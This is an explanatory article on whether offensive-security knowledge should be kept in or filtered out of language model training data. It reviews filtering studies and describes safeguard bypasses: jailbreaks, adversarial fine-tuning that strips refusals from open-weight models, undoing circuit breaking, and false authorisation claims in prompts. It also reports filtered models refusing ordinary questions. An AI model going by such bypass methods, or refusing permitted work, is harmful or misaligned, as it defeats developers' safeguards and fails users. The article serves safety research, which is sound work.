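# Offensive-security knowledge in language model training data: keeping it, removing it, and the effect of framing

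## What offensive-security knowledge is and how a model acquires it

Offensive-security knowledge consists of facts, methods and code for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Criminals and spies use it to break in, security staff use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before somebody else does, and teachers put it into textbooks, courses and competitions. Much of it is public, so large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick it up from the very large collections of writing they learn from. Some developers also train their models on it deliberately.

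People disagree about whether models should have offensive-security knowledge, and developers have three broad options. They can remove the material from the training data so that the model never learns how to attack a system. They can keep it and rely on the surrounding text, which presents it as teaching or permitted work, to shape how the model uses it. Or they can confine it to a part of the model that they can switch off, and switch that part on only for approved users.

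### The security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that somebody can abuse. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen definitions, most of them variations on a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. The *Vulnerability* page of CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, instead defines a vulnerability as whatever allows somebody to violate a security policy, whether the policy is written down or just understood. That definition covers bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems as well as programming mistakes. An exploit is the code or procedure that abuses the flaw. BSA, a trade association of software companies, defines an exploit more narrowly, as a program or sample code that uses a vulnerability to make a system behave in unintended ways.

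A textbook chapter on SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws on the web, might describe a shop's website with a search box. The programmer has built the database command by pasting whatever the visitor types into a line of SQL, a language in which websites send commands to their databases. This works for nearly all visitors. But a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can change the meaning of the command, and the database will run the altered version, which may return other customers' records or delete them. The pasting is the vulnerability, and the exploit is the text that the attacker types, or a script that submits it automatically. The chapter would print a faulty program and a sample of hostile input, followed by the repair, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database handles the text only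 as data.

None of this is secret. After attackers used the flaw in a file-transfer product to reach thousands of organisations, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The agencies note that the database system MySQL had offered the repair since 2004. Critics were calling the flaw "unforgivable" by 2007, but programmers kept making the mistake.

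A penetration test is an attack that the system's owner has agreed to. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes testers "using the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers", often against real systems and real data. Other definitions add that testers work under specific constraints. According to NIST (2008), these constraints come from rules of engagement that the parties settle before the test starts. The agreement distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in, but it does not appear in the commands the tester types. Someone who sees only those commands, as a language model usually does, cannot tell which is happening.

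A capture-the-flag exercise gives participants a target that is meant to be attacked. The organisers plant flaws in a program or website, hide a short string of text (the flag) behind them, and award points to whoever retrieves it. Students use such exercises to learn, and employers use them to judge applicants.

Dual-use material serves both protective and harmful purposes. The SQL chapter is one example, and MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry on SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, is another. It has faulty programs, sample attacks and repairs on one page, with separate views for educators and for readers with practical needs, such as penetration testers. The attack and the repair are also hard to understand separately. A programmer who knows only that apostrophes are dangerous may strip them all out, and MITRE points out that the website will then record the wrong name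 for a customer called O'Reilly. MITRE also warns that lists of forbidden input are full of gaps. To see why separating command from data is the better repair, the programmer has to know roughly how the attack works. Other material is less balanced. For example, a finished exploit for a product that most users have not yet updated is more immediately useful to an attacker than the chapter is, though a defender may still want it to check whether the update works.

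### How the material enters a model

Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer gathers a huge body of text (the corpus), splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a document with the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

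L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce the total loss. The formula has no term for whether a passage is true, wise or dangerous, so the faulty program in the SQL chapter, the hostile input and the repair all count by the same rule. But the words before a passage do affect the prediction. After a sentence that announces an unsafe program, an unsafe program is more likely to follow than a safe one.

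Descriptions of security flaws usually enter a model's training data during pretraining. They include textbook explanations, reports of break-ins, MITRE's catalogue of classes of weakness, and CVE records, which are numbered public notices of individual vulnerabilities in particular products. For a general-purpose model, they come from web pages, books and papers. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a family of models, lists these sources and code for its text corpus. It gives 26 trillion tokens for the text-only part of pretraining in the smaller model and 27 trillion in the larger.

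How much security text survives in a corpus of that kind is partly accidental. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Cisco built a security model. The team decided not to use FineWeb, a large public web corpus, because its filter for English would discard CVE descriptions, whose abbreviations, code and broken sentences lower their score. Instead, the team collected about 4 tebibytes of pages, cleaned them down to 5.1 billion tokens, and used this text to continue pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The cleaned text is about one five-thousandth the size of the general corpus that Xiaomi used for its larger model, but all of it concerns security, and the team repeated the documents on attackers' tactics and techniques to give them more weight.

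Working code and procedures go beyond describing a flaw and give the steps of an attack. In the SQL chapter, they are the sample hostile input and any script that submits it. Other sources include public exploit archives, the source code of testing tools, and the walkthroughs that contestants publish after capture-the-flag events. Pretraining data includes this material along with other public code, and developers of specialised models can add more during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A typical fine-tuning example consists of a request and a good answer. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but developers commonly compute it only on the answer's tokens, with the request as context.

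Fine-tuning sets for security contain a lot of description too. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe training the Cisco model further on about two million examples. Over a quarter of these were on security, including questions about CVE records and known attack techniques. (They put the model's earlier security corpus at 8 billion tokens, while Kassianik and colleagues give 5.1 billion.) They also mention an older model, Lily-Cybersecurity, whose makers fine-tuned it on 22,000 hand-written question-and-answer pairs, some of them about penetration testing.

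Practice tasks do not require the developer to supply an answer. They are used mainly in reinforcement learning, a stage that usually follows fine-tuning. The model attempts each task several times (five in the work of Yang and colleagues, sixteen in Xiaomi's), and an automatic check scores each attempt. Training then makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. Xiaomi's formula again uses the logarithm of the token's probability, but multiplies it by the advantage, a number that reflects how well an attempt did compared with the others on the same task.

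Capture-the-flag exercises suit this method well because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) introduces a generator that produces such puzzles from 50 families of cryptographic algorithms, so people don't have to write each one. Xiaomi uses real bugs, giving the model a project's source code and a description of one known bug, and the model has to produce an input that triggers it. The check compares the resulting crash with the original record. OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. *MiMo-V2.6* describes triggering a known bug in this way as a "foundational offensive-security skill" on which exploit development depends.

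The match between material and training stage is only a rule of thumb. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), researchers set up 658 capture-the-flag challenges, had models attempt them, and used 486 verified runs as training examples, so records of practice became training text. Still, practice tasks complicate any dispute that concerns documents alone, because a developer could remove every exploit from the pretraining corpus and then teach the model to trigger bugs by rewarding it for doing so.

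### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish a model's capabilities, meaning what it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, meaning its behavioural tendencies. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a biological weapon but refrains from doing so. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise separates the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models with access to dangerous tools, contrasts what models can do with what they would do.

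A model that has learned the SQL chapter thoroughly can write the repaired program, the faulty program and the hostile input. Its tendencies determine which of these it writes for a student, a shop owner, or a stranger who supplies somebody else's web address. Knowledge and tendency are separate, so a model without the knowledge may still accept a request to attack a website and then fail.

Data filtering removes chosen documents or tokens before training to limit a model's capabilities, while most framing is meant to change its tendencies. For example, a developer may put a warning before a hostile input but keep the input in the training data, hoping to influence when the model produces something similar. Tendencies are harder to predict than capabilities because some appear without anyone having taught them. The most important case for security material is emergent misalignment, in which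 fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

Capabilities and tendencies also need different tests. To measure a capability, a tester has to get the model to try as hard as it can, and a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists "dual-use cyber" knowledge beside chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge as something to assess, acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. To measure a tendency, a tester needs realistic circumstances. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to short written scenarios are poor evidence of how it will act as an agent, when it has tools and a long stream of untidy information to deal with. Their argument is partly conceptual, and they acknowledge that the question is empirically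 open, but it is a reason for caution about framing experiments that measure only a model's written answers to questions.

### Where framing can stand

Framing is the text around a piece of content that indicates what the content is for or how to interpret it. Warning framing presents the content as an example of what not to do. Educational framing presents it as something requested for teaching or another legitimate purpose. The position of the framing matters as well as its wording, because framing helps change the model's weights only in some positions.

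A developer can add framing to a document in the corpus, such as a paragraph before the SQL chapter explaining that the sample attack is there to help defenders, or a label marking the hostile input as unsafe. In ordinary pretraining, the model then learns to predict the framing and the content together. Many documents already contain framing because textbook authors and security researchers write warnings themselves.

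In fine-tuning, the request can supply the framing. Suppose the answer in a training example is the faulty search page, with no mention of the flaw. That answer fails a user who asked only for a search page, but it is right for a user who asked for an unsafe one to show to a class. If the loss counts only the answer, the model has to predict the same tokens in both cases, and only the context differs. How far the learned behavior carries over to other kinds of request is an empirical question.

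After deployment, framing appears in the user's prompt, typically as a claim of authorisation, such as a statement that the site's owner has given written permission for a test. It doesn't change the model's weights and affects only the conversation in which it appears. The strength of the effect depends on earlier training and on any instructions the developer has added. The model receives the claim but not the agreement behind it. The developer chooses the framing in the corpus and in fine-tuning and can check whether it is accurate, whereas the user chooses the framing in a prompt, and an attacker can claim written permission as easily as a tester can.

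## The case for removing it, and how filtering works

Developers mostly handle dangerous requests by training a model to refuse them. Refusal training changes the model's tendencies but leaves its knowledge in the weights, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still get the knowledge. A user can do this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer something it would normally refuse. Someone with a copy of the weights can also use adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model further until it stops refusing or regains a skill the developer tried to suppress.

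Adversarial fine-tuning is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that keeps the weights private can screen what users type, block suspicious answers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but nobody can do this for copies that others have already downloaded. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo the existing safeguards on open-weight models with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Unlearning, further training meant to erase a capability, has the same weakness. They quote Jain and colleagues' earlier description of fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

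Supporters of data filtering want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model rather than add safeguards to a model that already has it. If a model never learned how to attack a system, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model has to teach it the subject from the beginning. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the study, argues in its post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb would be of little use to a bomber even if it never refused a request. EleutherAI hopes filtering will hold off attackers who have little data, but doesn't expect a filtered model to withstand fine-tuning on an unlimited supply of good material.

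O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the argument for filtering out knowledge extends to tendencies. Other researchers have found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes produces models that, after safety training, are easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, whereas a scientific or engineering fact comes from a small set of documents that a developer can find and remove. A CVE record fits that description well, but the ability to notice careless input handling fits it less well because ordinary programming text may also teach it.

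### What a security filter would take out

One proposal, from a writer with a security background, would exclude text about individual vulnerabilities and exploits, including every CVE record, and about whole classes of vulnerability, such as heap overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. It would also exclude text about the protections that compilers and operating systems add against exploits, and the techniques attackers use to get around them. The same would apply to tools such as penetration-testing kits, programs for analysing compiled code, and fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs to try to crash it. The writer was less certain about excluding technical accounts of real break-ins and the source code of heavily attacked components, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic.

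The writer expected such a filter to be easy to build, since a developer could fine-tune a small language model to spot the text. Most users would never miss the removed material. Penetration testers and armed forces would, but they could train their own narrow models. Because current models need many examples to learn something, a filter that let a little through might still be mostly effective. The writer accepted that filtering would only make misuse harder, because an attacker could fine-tune the missing material back in, and a sufficiently capable model could look it up or work out attacks for itself.

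A reader objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure programs, and that people in a hurry would put those programs on the internet. The writer partly agreed, saying that common vulnerabilities and the ways to avoid them should probably stay in the data, at least for models that complete code. A filter could still remove material on exploit techniques, built-in protections and the details of past CVEs, which the writer thought ordinary programmers don't need. The original list excluded whole classes of vulnerability, so a filter built on it would remove the SQL chapter. With the revised list, the filter would probably keep most of that chapter.

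*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives a narrower definition. WMDP is a widely used set of test questions on hazardous subjects, accompanied by a collection of offensive-security text. Under the instructions for rating documents from 0 to 10, a document counts as offensive only if it has enough procedural detail or code for a reader to carry out an operation. A textbook that discusses hacking without that detail doesn't count. By this standard, a news report on SQL injection would be kept and a step-by-step walkthrough would be removed. The SQL chapter, which has one sample of hostile input, could be kept or removed.

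The experiments described below removed text on biology, medicine or weapons, but not offensive security. Published pretraining filters designed for security are harder to find. One may well exist, since according to EleutherAI, companies that report filtering for safety don't describe their methods, how much they remove, or what difference it makes. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's offensive-security documents only as examples of text to keep when training their biology filter.

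### Screening 400 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They worked with a fairly harmless proxy, the specialist biology that WMDP's questions test, so that they could publish their results. WMDP's makers had supplied 24,453 papers on the target subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The corpus they had to screen held about 410 million web documents (500 billion tokens), plus 50 billion tokens for annealing, a final phase of pretraining with a higher share of scientific papers and practice questions.

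The pipeline starts with a list of specialist terms. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted them from the target papers and then checked that each term indicated biological risk on its own. The team kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled papers. This left 6,178 terms, some narrow ("filoviruses") and others very broad ("bioinformatics"). A simple program then searched every document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data, which cleared 91.58% of the pretraining corpus with very little computation.

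A classifier can then check the documents the list has flagged. The team used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, fine-tuned to output a score between 0 and 1. Its 198,184 training documents included target papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because relevant material on the web often looks nothing like a journal paper. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The team set this threshold at 0.0105, so even a low score was enough to remove a document. In a variant with the threshold at 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

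Of the two main filters, the strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it caught, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but also used the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even with the classifier running throughout.

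The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The models shared the same design and settings and differed only in their training data. This tests the effect of the data better than comparing finished products from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

### What the filtered models had failed to learn

WMDP's questions each have four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. To limit such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. In another version of the test, they never showed the model the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable as its choice. They tested general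 knowledge with benchmarks including MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects.

| Training data | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when the options were scored separately. The weakly filtered model scored nine points above chance when the options were together, half the unfiltered model's lead of 18 points. EleutherAI's statement that its best filters reduced the biology score to near chance therefore fits the first version of the test much better than the second. The damage to general knowledge was small in both cases. The models were modest, though. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the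 standard biology test, and that model could not have competed with other open models of its size.

The team next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned them for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the papers that WMDP's makers had drawn questions from. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model. The team also applied circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of target text, to an unfiltered model. Before any tampering, this worked about as well as filtering, and somewhat better on multiple-choice questions. But a little adversarial fine-tuning returned the model's biology score to its original level. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles also undid the circuit breaking, while the same training didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that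 circuit breaking had only hidden knowledge that filtering had kept out.

To go beyond filtering, the team had Claude rewrite the target papers with false content and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The false papers gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and often raised the biology score. The team suspects that text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

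Filtering also did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers, each hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

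This is a serious gap for security, because a user can paste the SQL chapter into a prompt, and a model with a search tool can fetch a CVE record by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the material directly, so the model adds little. Their reply is more convincing for a question about a fact than for a request to write and test an exploit, where the model also does the writing and testing. They see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, because those companies could attach a library of dual-use material for trusted users and withhold it from everyone else.

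### How a good classifier removes the wrong documents

Every filter makes mistakes, and how many it makes depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are offensive-security text and 990,000 are not. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of the offensive-security documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (its false-positive rate).

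The filter removes 9,500 targets and misses 500. It also removes 2% of the 990,000 other documents, which is 19,800. Only about 32% of the 29,300 removed documents are targets, a share called the filter's precision. Precision is low because other documents outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so a 2% error rate among them removes more documents than a 95% success rate among targets. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.5% and the filter still caught 9,500 targets, it would wrongly remove 4,950 documents and precision would rise to 66%. But raising the threshold to reach that rate usually makes the filter miss more targets.

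A classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random. The 19,800 documents it wrongly removes will tend to resemble the target, as secure programming guides, software update notes, and chapters that print an attack beside its fix do. Losing the same number at random would hardly matter. The 500 documents it misses may also be unusual, perhaps because they are in another language or consist mostly of code. If several explain the same technique, the model may still learn it.

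The word list in *Deep Ignorance* was much less precise than the invented classifier because its makers wanted to miss as few targets as possible. On labelled test documents, more than a third of which were targets, its recall was 98% and its precision was between 44% and 58%. Targets were far rarer in the real corpus. The word list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, while the variant that also used a classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, removed 0.94%. By that classifier's judgement, only about one in nine of the documents that the list removed was a target.

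Filtering hardly lowered general test scores, and EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That conclusion is fair for biology, since a model probably gains little of its general ability from virology papers. It may not hold for security, because security text overlaps far more with programming text.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons data

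Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and pretrained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on the filtered data and the other on the full data, and both saw the same number of examples.

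Much of the work was finding the text to remove. The method that needed the least compute counted the names of dangerous substances and similar terms, while the one that needed the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge documents against written rules. Another method compared two models' losses on each document. A model specialised in weapons text predicts such text much better than an ordinary model does, so a large gap between their losses suggests that the document is about weapons.

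The team had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so it had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. It then ranked the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude with written rules scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried the small model as a first screen with Claude as a second check. This combination worked worse than the small model alone, and models trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Claude scored well. A security filter tuned on synthetic examples could have the same problem.

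With the small model as the filter, accuracy on WMDP's weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, although the scores differ by only 2.9 points. Their calculation starts from the fact that a model with no knowledge at all would score 25% by guessing, so that only the part of a score above 25% counts as a sign of knowledge:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

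Filtering cut the model's lead over chance by 33%. Dividing the 2.9-point drop by the full unfiltered score of 33.7 would give a cut of only 9%, but it would count lucky guesses as knowledge. Subtracting the chance score first is reasonable, though it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the cut could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model also showed little knowledge, and the filtered model kept about two thirds of it, which is a weaker result than the argument for removal would suggest.

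The filter caused no significant drop on general tests, including one of how well the model predicts code. This is only mildly reassuring about filtering offensive-security text, because weapons text has little in common with code, so removing it shouldn't do much harm to the model's grasp of code. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

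### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole chapter on SQL, even if only some passages describe attacks. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) try to remove only the offending passages. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. A document filter could have prevented this only by discarding a lot of good English text. They test their method by filtering out medicine while trying to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

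To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford started with features inside an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activation, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the words on both sides of a token, which it needs because a word such as "virus" may refer to a disease or a malicious program.

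They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. The loss from ordinary pretraining becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In removal, a placeholder also replaces the flagged token, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps the surrounding sentence intact, but the model may learn something from reading the hidden subject. Removal prevents that and leaves holes in the text. For the same damage to medical knowledge, token filtering did less harm to biology than document filtering did.

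Rathi and Radford report a "7000× compute slowdown" for their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. To calculate it, they measure a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much computation an unfiltered training run would need to reach the same loss. It would need about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model used, so in medicine the filtered model is no better than a tiny, briefly trained unfiltered one. The equivalent slowdown for document filtering is about 30×. Both figures grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter larger models. However, the training computation for their models spans only about two orders of magnitude, so the 7000× figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered trend below the smallest model they trained.

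Other tests also showed that the models had lost a great deal of medical knowledge. They scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One model, asked about common health problems, wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models showed no noticeable loss on science subjects further from medicine.

Rathi and Radford separately tested how hard the filtering is to undo, which the 7,000 figure doesn't measure. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, and compared the amount of fine-tuning needed with that for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal representation of target text towards random values. At the largest size, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, and loss masking took three times as much. Document filtering took only 1.5 times as much,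 a far smaller advantage in resisting later training than O'Brien and colleagues had found.

Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry about filtering, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered the ordinary ones. After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine, so a model filtered for security might be unable to refuse a request for an attack while still answering a question about how to fix the flaw.

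When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective. A low threshold, which removes many more tokens, can compensate if the model is large enough, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. They say this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the developer cares most about how the model behaves towards its users. They still consider it the safer choice while protections added after pretraining remain so fragile.

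### Training against the removed text

Filtering normally leaves the removed documents unused. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of them to push the model away from the subject while pretraining is still going on. Medicine is again the removed domain. A classifier ranks the documents in the corpus, and the top-ranked ones, amounting to 20% of all tokens, are left out of ordinary training. The most medical quarter of that material serves for suppression. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on these documents, raising its loss where training would usually lower it. Without the details of the optimiser, the step is

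θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss on the medical documents rises fastest, η for the current learning rate, and c for the strength of suppression (5 in most of the runs and 3 in the largest model).

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and measured how many million tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

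| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, undoing suppression took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. Suppression barely changed the model's general loss but made it worse at biology. An attacker still needs only about twenty novels' worth of medical text to undo suppression, or 0.010% of the pretraining data, and roughly one novel's worth to undo document filtering. The attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran overcame every method in the comparison.

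These totals are very different from the 305 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what the studies measure. Glarou and Jaggi measure how soon a model can predict medical papers as well as before, and some of that recovery may come from learning the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues test whether a larger model can answer questions on a narrower subject.

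Suppression also makes a classifier's mistakes more harmful. Wrongly flagging a document normally just keeps it out of the training data, but with suppression the model may also be trained against it. In a security version of the method, wrongly flagging a guide to safe programming could teach the model to avoid writing fixes for vulnerabilities.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to undo a filter. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences written as letters, much as other language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. The team pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. They could identify most of these proteins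 from a biological database, so their filter didn't depend on a classifier guessing the topic of a document.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worked as intended. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Removing only some families of virus mostly affected predictions for those families, so the models weren't making up for the missing data by learning from related data. These results don't show whether a model could infer offensive-security knowledge from ordinary programming text.

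The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI work, and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. The fine-tuned models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Recovery cost more for larger models, so cost might become an obstacle for much larger ones, but the team didn't test models above 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars, though that run didn't fully restore the missing knowledge.

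Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, since someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands. They expect good data to be the real bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. For proteins, most of the relevant data is public, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to restrict access to the data or the models.

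Offensive security looks more like the protein case. Much of the public material is already sorted by product or type of flaw, so an attacker with the weights of a filtered model would have plenty to fine-tune it on. A company that keeps its weights private is in a better position, because outsiders can't fine-tune the model without the company's permission.

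## The case for keeping it, with educational or authorised framing

There are three arguments for keeping offensive-security material in training data, and a developer could accept any one of them without the others. First, security text is so abundant in public that a filter is easy to undo, and supporters argue that if attackers can get the knowledge anyway, removing it from a model mainly hurts the people who defend systems. Second, a model may have to know harmful material to recognise and refuse it. Third, some researchers propose rewriting the material as lessons, which they expect to preserve the information and improve the model's behaviour.

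### What defenders need

A security team uses much the same knowledge as the attackers it is trying to stop. It works out what malware does, and it tests its own website for SQL injection by sending the site hostile input. When deciding which of several hundred newly reported flaws to fix first, it has to judge how easily somebody could exploit each one. A model that had never learned how attacks work would be poor at helping with these tasks.

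Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco make this case for Foundation-Sec-8B, the security model they released in April 2025. They criticise the restrictive safeguards on commercial models, which can hinder defenders, and point out that serious attackers have the data and computing power to train their own models. They said they wanted to "level the playing field" for defenders.

The team collected its text with a web crawler that started from security sites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance check. It used custom programs to gather material from valuable sites that the crawler handled badly. The relevance check began as a list of about 800 security terms, which caught most of the right pages but also many wrong ones. The team therefore trained a small classifier, with an F1 score of 0.924, on 26,000 documents that another language model had labelled as related or unrelated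 to cybersecurity. The pipeline discarded about 90% of the files. The team dropped most of its rule-based quality checks after finding that they removed some pages from the CVE database and from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques.

The Cisco team's method is close to the one in *Deep Ignorance*, except that the team kept the documents it flagged instead of removing them. The labels recorded only whether a document concerned security, so the corpus mixes material for attackers and defenders.

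Continued pretraining on this corpus improved Llama 3.1-8B's scores on two security tests but not on two broader ones. When the model had to name the class of a flaw from its description, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 72.0%, about level with the 70.9% of the much larger Llama 3.1-70B. On questions about threat intelligence, which covers attackers and their methods, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. On the two broader sets of security questions, one score stayed at 84.8% and the other fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 59.3%.

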